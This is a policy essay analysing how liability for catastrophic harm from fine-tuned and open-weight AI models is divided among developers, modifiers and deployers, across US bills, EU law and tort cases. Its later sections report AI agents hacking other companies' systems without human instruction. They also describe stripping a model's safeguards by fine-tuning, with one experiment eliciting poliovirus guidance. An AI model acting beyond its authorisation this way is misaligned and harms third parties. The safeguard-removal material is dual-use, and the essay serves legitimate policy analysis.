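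The "chain of development" ties the original developer to modified models. It consists of the frontier developers whose work on a model, or on one of its predecessors, contributed to the abilities or setup that led to the harm. The chain includes the developer of the base model and any frontier developers that materially fine-tuned the model or released its weights. A developer can escape only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it.

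The chain also extends to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs. A rival could distil a hosted model through an ordinary API account, in breach of the developer's terms of service, and the wording could still put the original developer in the chain. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that developers should pay because they have control.

Liability within the chain is joint and several. Suppose that, before the firm built its product, a second frontier developer had improved the hacking ability of the company's model and republished it. The hospital could collect the whole $1 billion from either developer. If the company paid and a court put its causal share at 30 percent, it could recover $700 million from the other developer. Courts would consider what each developer had contributed to the model's abilities and to the way it was deployed, and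 how close the developer's actions were to the harm. The Act creates no right to contribution from the firm or the customer.

### Published weights and the five-year clause

A separate clause makes a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, within five years of release.

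The special clause may help open-weight developers, although the institute presents it as a responsibility that comes with releasing weights. The Act's general rule makes frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm, foreseeable or not, with no end date, and the chain of development already includes developers that release weights. If the clause replaces the general rule, a company that publishes its model gains a defence and a time limit on its liability that a company hosting its model does not have. If the clause only supplements the general rule, it adds almost nothing. The institute's summary repeats the five-year period, which suggests that the institute meant the clause as a limit.

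Suppose the company published its weights in January 2027. If the clause is a limit, an attack on the hospital in December 2031 would fall within the five years, but an identical attack in February 2032 would not. The hospital would also have to show that the attack was foreseeable. This should be fairly easy for hacking, a familiar misuse, but it would be harder if someone discovered an unsuspected ability years after release. The institute gives no reason for choosing five years. A fixed end date would make the risk easier to insure, but a copy of the weights keeps its abilities after five years, and better scaffolding may make it more dangerous.

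### Who is exempt, and from what

Section 6 exempts everyone except the frontier developers in the chain. Its examples of exempt parties include deployers, businesses that build products around a model, resellers, cloud providers, end users and universities. A company under the developer's control is not exempt, so a developer cannot avoid liability by deploying a model through a subsidiary. In the running case, the customer who attacked the hospital is exempt. So is the firm that fine-tuned the model, because it has never done a training run close to 10^26 operations.

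The firm and the customer are exempt only from this Act, however. Section 8 preserves all other claims, including negligence and product liability, so the hospital could still sue them under ordinary law. The company might also seek contribution from them under that law, since the Act does not forbid it.

The Act therefore falls short of full channeling, whether legal or economic. The hospital gains a stronger claim against the company, but the firm keeps all the liability it has today and still needs its own insurance. The Act thus gives up the saving that made nuclear suppliers and insurers want channeling. In return, victims keep the right to sue everyone, which the victims of Fukushima did not have.

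Section 7 voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's losses from liability under the Act. The firm therefore could not promise to repay the company, although the nuclear treaties allow suppliers to make such promises to operators. A developer could still promise to cover its customers' losses, which Arnold also wanted to allow.

Read literally, this clause could also void the company's insurance. An insurer agrees by contract to cover a developer's losses and is not itself a frontier developer, and the Act makes no exception for insurers. A court would probably avoid that result, because the institute describes the clause as protection for smaller businesses against predatory contracts, but a law about catastrophic losses should not leave this unclear.

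The Act neither requires insurance nor caps what a developer owes. The institute warns in its summary that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could cover, and such a failure could easily bankrupt the developer too. Victims would then be in the same position as TEPCO's victims, except that the Act provides no public money to pay what the developer can't.

The institute handles modification differently in a companion bill on product liability. The bill would treat developers as manufacturers, except for models that someone else has substantially altered (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Its definition of substantial alteration refers to modifications that materially change a model's capabilities. The firm's training on attack code might well qualify, and the hospital's product liability claim against the company could then fail even if its claim under the ARCH Act succeeded.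 The institute seems to accept the usual rule that a large enough change moves liability away from the original maker, and to set it aside only for catastrophes.

### Two drafts in Congress

Federal proposals for developer liability have focused more on models that misbehave than on people who modify them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

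Their summary does not mention fine-tuned versions. Under a rule in those terms, the hospital would have to prove that the firm's product was still the company's model, and that the attack was unintended even though the model did exactly what the customer asked. The second point would be easier to prove if the customer had aimed the product at its own network and the model had strayed into the hospital's.

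The sponsors seem to have accidents of this kind in mind. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A rule about unintended actions would cover much less of the modification problem than the ARCH Act does, because some people modify models to make them do harm when asked.

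Hashim and colleagues report that the draft federal SAFE AI Act would not override stronger state laws, so a state could adopt the ARCH Act alongside it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan wants to clarify developers' liability for harm that their agents cause. Agents are AI systems that can take actions by themselves. In the running case, the firm's scaffolding turned the company's model into an agent. A law about developers' own agents would reach the company only if it also covered agents that others built from its models.

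### How the proposals compare

The table compares these proposals with nuclear law. Its last column is based on Hashim and colleagues, who describe which actions the SAFE draft would make developers liable for but not the other terms of that liability.

| Feature | Nuclear law | Trout | ARCH Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes under the treaties; in the US, guaranteed only after an NRC declaration | Yes | Yes, for catastrophic harm | Not specified |
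| Exclusive | Yes under the treaties; in the US, victims can sue others, but the operator's coverage pays | Yes | No; other claims survive | Not specified |
| Capped | In the US, at about $16.3 billion; in Japan, no cap | Yes, at an amount still to be set | No | Not specified |
| Insured | Yes, compulsory | Yes, compulsory | Not required | Not specified |
| Reaches modified models | No direct equivalent, but the operator pays even if a supplier's part was faulty | Not addressed | Yes; for published weights, probably for five years | Not specified; covers models' unintended actions |

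## The case for dividing responsibility among developer, modifier and deployer

Several parties shape a modified model and its use, and each can reduce the danger in ways the others cannot. In the running case, the company that developed the model chose the training data and decided to publish the weights. The firm that modified it chose which refusals to remove and whom to sell to, and the customer chose the target. Supporters of divided responsibility want each party to pay for the risk that it added and could reasonably have avoided.

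Supporters of divided liability object mainly that exclusive developer liability gives everyone else no reason to be careful. Suppose the firm could halve the yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of the $1 billion outage by spending $20,000 a year on checking its customers. The checks would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, but if only the developer can be liable, the firm saves nothing by making them. If the firm owes half of any loss and can afford to pay it, the checks reduce its expected liability by $250,000 a year. With only $5 million, however, the firm would save just $2,500 a year, less than the checks cost, so dividing liability does little to make judgment-proof parties careful.

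Politicians who favour liability often don't say how it should be divided. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the creators of AI should be liable for what they "build and generate". But American law does not make clear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is liable when an AI agent does harm.

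### Substantial alteration

American courts were deciding who is liable for harm from modified products long before AI. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". A substantial alteration by someone else can therefore free the original maker from strict liability.

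New York's highest court applied this idea broadly in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept hands away from the moulds. The buyer wanted to mould beads directly onto a cord, which was impossible with the gate intact, so the buyer cut a hole in it. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole and into the moulds. The jury heard evidence that Reed-Prentice knew, or should have known, that this customer could not string beads without altering the gate. It assigned 40 percent of the responsibility to Reed-Prentice and 60 percent to the employer. The court nevertheless dismissed the claim, holding that a manufacturer is not liable for an alteration that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

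If a court treated a model's refusals as its safety gate, the company in the running case would have a strong defence, even though everyone in the industry knows that people remove refusals by fine-tuning.

New York's courts later narrowed the rule. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. The court held that a jury could find the forklift defective because its maker had deliberately built it to work without the guard. A developer that publishes its filters as separate programs, which users can leave out, is in much the same position as the forklift maker. Refusals trained into the weights are more like the gate on the moulding machine, because someone has to alter the model to remove them.

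In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn of the danger even when an alteration defeats a claim about the machine's design. A jury assigned 5 percent of the responsibility to Hobart, the manufacturer, and 95 percent to the store, although a later jury found the employee one-third responsible. An AI developer could easily meet a similar duty by telling users that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but such a warning is very unlikely to have stopped the customer who attacked the hospital.

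Other states give foreseeability much more weight. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court allowed a claim over a die-casting machine that its buyer had altered. The manufacturer could be liable if it should have foreseen the alteration and if the machine's original lack of a safety device had helped cause the injury. Under that approach, the more common a kind of fine-tuning becomes, the less it protects the original developer. On the same facts, the developer might well win in New York but would face a trial in New Jersey.

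### Components, criminals and percentages

The company could also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective. Otherwise, the maker is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

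This rule mainly protects suppliers of general-purpose materials, who cannot study everything their customers might make. In the 1980s, Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, many of which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which won in a federal appeals court in 1996. The ruling was reasonable in that Vitek had designed the implant, but it left patients with no claim against the company that could afford to pay them.

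Like Teflon, a general-purpose model has many uses that its maker did not choose. The comparison is weaker for dangerous abilities, because the published model may already have been able to write attack code, whereas Teflon cannot design an implant. The company's defence would also be weaker if its engineers had helped the firm adapt the model, because the company would then have participated in the integration.

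Even a component maker that did not participate may have to warn people. *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a Supreme Court case under maritime law, concerned equipment that the Navy could use only after adding asbestos. The Court held that the manufacturers had a duty to warn if their product required the dangerous part, they knew or had reason to know that the combination was likely to be dangerous, and they had no reason to think its users would realise this. Most general-purpose models do not require dangerous modifications, so their developers would probably fall outside this rule.

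The company's third argument is that the customer's attack was a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the company from liability. Even a deliberate crime does not excuse a defendant who was negligent because such a crime was likely. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk is partly to blame if a burglar uses them. Similarly, if the company was negligent because it published a model that criminals could easily turn against hospitals, an attack on a hospital is the kind of harm it should have guarded against.

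If none of these arguments relieves the company of liability, a jury can apportion the loss, as the juries did in *Robinson* and *Liriano*. States differ on how much a victim can then collect from each defendant. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but owe only their own shares of damages for pain and suffering.

Suppose the outage delays treatment for a stroke patient. She loses $6 million in earnings and medical costs, and a court values her suffering at $4 million. The jury finds all three parties negligent and assigns 10 percent of the fault to the company, 50 percent to the firm and 40 percent to the customer, who has no money. In California, she could collect the whole $6 million from the company. For her suffering, she could collect $400,000 from the company and $2 million from the firm, losing only the customer's $1.6 million share. LawAI wants Congress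 to establish joint and several liability for harm involving AI, and to consider limiting how powerful developers use contracts to pass the cost to others.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

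A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" would be liable as a developer. The change must be deliberate, must alter the product's purpose, function, design or intended use, and must be one the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. A change that only reduces risk does not count. A deployer would also be liable as a developer if its intentional misuse of the product caused the harm.

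The bill gives the original developer a defence to strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. The defence fails if a weakness in the base model contributed at all, and it does not apply to a claim that the developer was careless.

Deployers who did nothing wrong get more protection. If such a deployer asks, a court must dismiss it from the case as long as the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, with a right to recover the money from the developer later. This helps a victim when the deployer is a large bank. But a small business using an open-weight model from abroad could become liable in place of a company it had never dealt with, and its right to repayment would probably be worth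 nothing.

The rule for harm that both parties caused is badly drafted. Under it, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". "Jointly" and "portion" conflict, so a court would have to decide which prevails.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even one over earlier conduct. It would therefore cover weights that developers have already published.

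### The Frontier AI Product Liability Act

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the Future of Life Institute's companion to the ARCH Act, has a narrow exception for substantially altered models. It applies only if the alteration materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks, the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change when it released or last updated the model, and the change was the proximate cause of the harm.

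The bill then lists changes that never count as substantial alterations, including routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering and giving a model documents to consult. The broadest exclusion covers any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Training a model on attack code changes what it can do, but the developer would have trouble claiming that it never expected anyone to try. Tsalidis also puts the burden on the developer to prove both that an alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm.

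For open-weight models, this exception may almost never apply. Publishing weights enables nearly every modification anyone makes to them, and a developer knows this when it publishes. The developer would be most likely to qualify if the modifier used a surprising method, such as a scaffold that gave the model an ability experts had thought years away.

To win against the developer, the patient would still have to show that the model was defective, which the ARCH Act would not require. A court would consider, among other things, whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning and whether the developer had tested for this before releasing the weights. Developers would have to keep records of their tests and incidents for at least six years. If a developer could not produce its records, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

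Several parties could be liable at once. Every frontier developer that contributed to a model would count as a manufacturer, and distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable with them if their own conduct was a proximate cause. A party that paid could seek contribution from the others. When dividing the loss, courts would consider how much each party contributed to the model's abilities and how much it knew about the risks. This rule divides responsibility, but the developer would nearly always remain a defendant.

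### Hacking agents and other software

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, already covers the customer who knowingly attacked the hospital. It is much less useful when nobody told an AI agent to break in, because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI could say that no human had told them to. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this excuse works only once, since a company that has seen several such hacks knows what its agents can do.

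At the start of October 2026, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, an amendment to the hacking law. It would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage; a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

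This is a simple form of divided responsibility, because each party answers for its own knowledge and conduct. As with the CLAIM Act, its effect on modified models depends on who counts as an agent's developer. If both the company and the firm count, a court would have to decide whether refusals that a few hours of fine-tuning can remove are reasonable measures. The knowledge test would give the company little protection, since any developer of a capable programming model now has reason to know that the model may be able to hack.

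The July text of another bill in the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

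That exclusion would not help the company much. The firm's scaffold is other software, but the model contributed materially because it chose the targets and wrote the attacks. The exclusion would make a difference if an ordinary hacking program had shut down the hospital and the model had only drafted the ransom note. It also affects only which risks a developer must manage, not who pays damages. Elsewhere, the FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification by the developer when the release calls for a new risk assessment. In the AI LEAD Act, a substantial modification is something a deployer does.

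### The European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. Manufacturers are strictly liable, but the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service becomes a manufacturer. If product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

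The reference to the initial risk assessment could give an advantage to companies that write thin ones. Fewer modifications would count as substantial if a company had written down every danger of fine-tuning, while a company with a thin assessment could say that it had foreseen nothing. Courts can limit this advantage, because they judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, whatever the manufacturer wrote down. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "should have known" is a better solution to the problem.

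The meaning of control may matter even more for open-weight models. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A licence that expressly permits fine-tuning might therefore keep the company responsible for what the firm did. But under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of another component merely by making it technically possible, and the company could argue that a general permission does no more than make fine-tuning possible. Until courts rule on this, a modifier cannot be sure whether it has replaced the original manufacturer as the liable party or shares liability with it.

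A modifier can escape liability if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag. It also works for scaffolding, since the modifier's software is separate from the model's weights. But fine-tuning may slightly change billions of weights at once, so the modifier would struggle to identify an untouched part of the model that contained the defect.

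The original manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use this defence for defects that come from software or updates within its control, so the defence is less useful to the developer of a hosted model. When several manufacturers are liable, the victim can claim the whole loss from any of them. A third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If a hacker exploits a defective product, the manufacturer must pay the victim in full and then try to recover the money from the hacker.

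The directive does not cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also allows only natural persons to claim compensation, so the hospital network could not use it to recover its $1 billion.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped such claimants bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) had called for strict liability for general-purpose AI and for the rules to cover both commercial and non-commercial open-source systems. The European Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 after member states and the Parliament failed to agree. A hospital network in Europe must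 now rely on each country's ordinary fault rules.

The AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, uses a numerical test for a different purpose. It imposes duties, such as documenting the model, on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier counts as a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used in the original training. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier that counts as a provider has duties only for its own changes. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time would reach the one-third threshold.

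### One patient, three tests

The AI LEAD Act and the European directive are designed mainly for injured people. The AI LEAD Act mentions harm to businesses, but it lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. The Future of Life Institute's bill relies on state product liability law, which often excludes purely financial losses. The three are easier to compare using the stroke patient's $10 million claim.

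She may find it hardest to prove that anything was defective, since the product did what the customer asked. She could argue that a safe attack tool would check that its target had consented, and that a safe model's refusals would not be so easy to remove. Suppose she succeeds, and the shares are again 10 percent for the company, 50 percent for the firm and 40 percent for the customer.

The company would probably have anticipated fine-tuning for security work, so the modification would not be substantial under the AI LEAD Act. The firm would still be liable, because it designed and coded its own product, which makes it a developer under the Act. The customer would be liable for intentional misuse. If "portion" means each party's share, the company would owe the patient only $1 million.

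Under the institute's bill, she could collect everything from the company, which would then have to seek contribution from the others. Under the European directive, the firm counts as the manufacturer of its product and owes her the full $10 million, but has only $5 million. Whether she gets the rest depends on whether the company's model was already defective when it was published.

| | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
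|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Probably liable for its own portion | Liable for the whole loss | Liable for the whole loss if the base model was defective |
| Firm | Liable for its own portion | Liable for the whole loss | Liable for the whole loss |
| Customer | Liable for its own portion | Liable for the whole loss | Not liable under the directive; national law applies |
| Most the patient can collect | $6 million | $10 million | $10 million, or $5 million if the base model was sound |

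The figures assume that she is the only claimant, and they depend heavily on foreseeability. If the base model had shown no hacking ability, and the firm had discovered a new training method that no expert expected to work, the company would have a good defence under all three rules, provided it had also taken reasonable care. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the firm alone and could collect at most $5 million. For a large enough catastrophe, the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act could still make the company pay.

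The most awkward feature of dividing responsibility by foreseeability is that it protects victims less against surprises than against dangers everyone expected. There is still a good argument for it, because a developer cannot take precautions against a modification that nobody could have imagined and can only decide whether to publish the model at all.

### Cheap changes and high thresholds

Courts decide after an accident whether an alteration was substantial, which may be too late for a small business that wants to know its duties in advance. Some legislators have therefore preferred numerical thresholds. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm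 from its model and from modified versions of it. If someone else spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the result would have counted as a new model, with the modifier replacing the original developer as its developer.

The main objection to thresholds of this kind is that danger does not depend much on cost. Some arithmetic on the running case shows how large the gap can be. The number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Suppose the company's model uses 100 billion weights for each token and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The firm fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples of 4,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens:

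6 × (100 billion weights) × (60 million tokens) = 3.6 × 10^19 operations

One third of the original training would be 10^26 operations, about 2.8 million times as many as the firm's job requires. A single rented chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do that job in 25 hours, for about $75 at $3 an hour. If trial-and-error training took a thousand times as much computing, it would cost $75,000, still far below California's $10 million. Scaffolding involves no training, so it cannot reach either threshold.

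Defenders of thresholds can reply that a change is usually cheap because the original developer already did the expensive part. If $75 of fine-tuning makes a model good at hacking, the base model presumably had most of the necessary capability already. It then seems fair to leave responsibility with the company that spent $100 million on it. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible when a modification fell below its threshold, so someone would still have been responsible for a cheaply modified model.

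The reply is sound on the original developer, but it leaves out the modifier. A firm that deliberately removes safeguards for $75 adds a great deal of risk, yet a cost threshold gives it no duties. Under the AI Act guideline, a small modification also does not make the modifier a provider, and the original provider's duties mainly concern the model it released. When someone cheaply changes a downloaded model, it is therefore possible that nobody has to document the new danger.

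A numerical threshold is easier to defend for deciding who must file documents than for deciding who must pay for an injury. Paperwork has to begin before any harm occurs, and demanding it from everyone who fine-tunes a model, however slightly, would be wasteful. A court awards damages after the harm, when it can examine what the modification did. Europe will now have a threshold for paperwork and a case-by-case rule for damages, so the firm could owe a patient €10 million for a modification too small to make it a provider under the AI Act.

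## Open-weight release: the case for sparing publishers and the effects of liability

Under most of the rules described so far, the company in the running case could face claims, even though it gave its model away and never dealt with the customer who attacked the hospital. Defenders of open-weight release argue that companies like this one cannot control a model after they publish it and receive little of the benefit it creates. If they also had to pay for strangers' crimes, many would probably stop publishing.

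### Responsibility and control

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that a developer's legal duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls. Many laws assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and can control its use, which is often untrue of open-source software and open-weight models.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, divides control among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The website that distributes the files controls which security checks to run on them. Whoever builds a product controls which tools it can access and which actions need a human's approval. In the running case, the firm, but not the company, could have made the firm's product ask for proof of consent before attacking a network.

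But this principle does not excuse the company entirely, because the company controlled the release. The only reason it can't recall the weights is that it chose to publish them. Similarly, a tiger's owner who opens the cage is liable for what the tiger does next, even though he can no longer call it back. Publishers can reasonably reply that a loose tiger does nobody any good, whereas a published model may help millions of people. But they are then defending publication by its benefits and have given up the argument about control.

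### Who collects the benefits

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives some idea of how large the uncollected benefits can be. It estimates that rewriting the world's widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, but that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses it had to write its own. The second figure is probably too high as a measure of benefit, since many firms would share the work or do without. Still, most of the value clearly goes to people who never paid the programmers.

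Full liability can stop a developer from releasing a model that does more good than harm, and the risk of this is greater when the developer collects a smaller share of the benefits. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits. A company that hosts the model and collects 20 percent of them will release it if the expected harm is below $2 billion. A company that publishes the weights and collects 2 percent will release it only if the expected harm is below $200 million. If the expected harm is $1 billion, the host will release the model and the publisher will not, although society would gain $9 billion from either release.

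Exempting publishers from liability would fix this, but it would also act as a subsidy. It would save publishers the cost of the harm their models are expected to cause, so the most dangerous models would receive the most help. Governments could instead pay for some of what publishers need, such as computing power and shared training data, which would encourage publication without favoring more dangerous models.

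Some publishers also earn more from their open-weight models than the argument suggests. According to Techdirt (2026), most of the leading Chinese developers of these models sell access to hosted versions. A company with a profitable hosting business can afford to pay for some of the harm its published weights cause.

### Marginal risk

Another argument for sparing publishers is that they should be liable only for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst describes a specific threat, then assesses how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences work. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse and considers how easily defenders could adapt. When the researchers applied this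 method to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models had added.

NTIA, the federal agency that advises the American president on telecommunications policy, took a similar approach in a 2024 report. It recommended collecting evidence about open models, including how far they lag behind proprietary ones, and changing policy only when the risks pass set thresholds.

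The difference between total and marginal risk can be large. Suppose criminals using models already on the internet have a 4-in-10,000 chance each year of causing the $1 billion hospital outage. The company publishes a better model, all the criminals switch to it, and the chance rises to 5 in 10,000. The release adds $100,000 a year in expected harm. But every attack now uses the company's model, so a rule making the company pay for all the harm would cost it $500,000 a year on average.

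A weakness of the marginal test is that every publisher can argue that the others contributed most of the risk. If ten companies each raise the chance of an outage by 1 in 10,000, together they raise it by 1 in 1,000, yet each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wisconsin's highest court faced a similar problem in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), where a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, even though the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway.

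The company that wants to publish will also usually be the one that has to estimate the marginal risk before release. LawAI criticises a similar exemption in a safety bill, under which a developer would not break the law if it reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model lacked dangerous capabilities. LawAI would rather hold developers liable even when nobody can prove that a dangerous capability was foreseeable.

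### The July 2026 letter

The argument over open weights became much more public in July 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models, and American officials considered restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, companies published an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which joined a few days late. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

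The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

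The letter does not mention liability for harm, but damages fit its call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", because nobody pays them until someone has proved harm. A company could sign the letter and consistently support some form of liability for publishers, although most signatories probably did not have such liability in mind.

The signatories also defend distillation as a widely used technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls this the one surprising part of the letter. The ARCH Act includes distilled models in its chain of development, so the more common distillation is, the more models an original developer could be liable for.

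### Anthropic's position and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement published by the company. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but none of these measures would compensate victims.

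Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence might take years. He thinks testing should settle such questions before release.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of a Chinese open-model company, who found the names missing from the letter "far more interesting" than those on it. Techdirt objects that if tests catch dangerous capabilities, restricting distillation doesn't improve safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It also expects mandatory tests to become a compliance exercise that only large companies can afford. Amodei, however, favours exempting less capable models.

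Anthropic sells access to closed models, so the suspicion is understandable. But Nvidia also sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and the letter's other signatories include many businesses built on open weights. Whether either side's argument is right doesn't depend on who profits from it.

The strongest challenge to the signatories is about timing. thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need better models than attackers, and need them first, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their systems. Open release can at best give both sides the same model at the same time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, by contrast, gives vetted organisations early use of Anthropic's security models without giving them the weights. An open release may therefore add substantial risk even if a hosted model has had the same abilities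 for months, because the host could choose its customers and monitor their use.

A regulator could test open models both with and without their safeguards. This would address some people's objection that testing is pointless because users can strip the safeguards out, sometimes within minutes. Tech Policy Press illustrates the concern with an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic and got an answer. The experiment does not establish the marginal risk, which depends on whether the answer was correct and how much it added to published biology.

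### Shields in Europe and California

Some laws already protect people who give software away. The European Union's Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Its introductory text defines this software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. It treats the supply as commercial if the supplier charges a price or asks for personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

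If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in it and the volunteer who wrote it is not. In the running case, this rule is close to the third answer in the introduction. If the exemption covered the company, the stroke patient could bring a product liability claim only against the firm, which has $5 million, so half of her $10 million claim would go unpaid.

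A hobbyist's model would easily qualify, but the company's probably would not if the company published the weights to attract customers to its paid services, though courts have yet to decide this. A licence that forbids certain uses, such as attacks on hospitals, might also disqualify a model, since people could not use it freely. This would unfortunately penalise publishers for trying to prevent misuse.

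California exempted open-source developers from a children's safety law. The 2025 act requires companies that provide operating systems to ask users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Apple can do this easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, and some versions have no central accounts. After open-source developers complained, legislators revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. According to Slater, Colorado took a similar approach.

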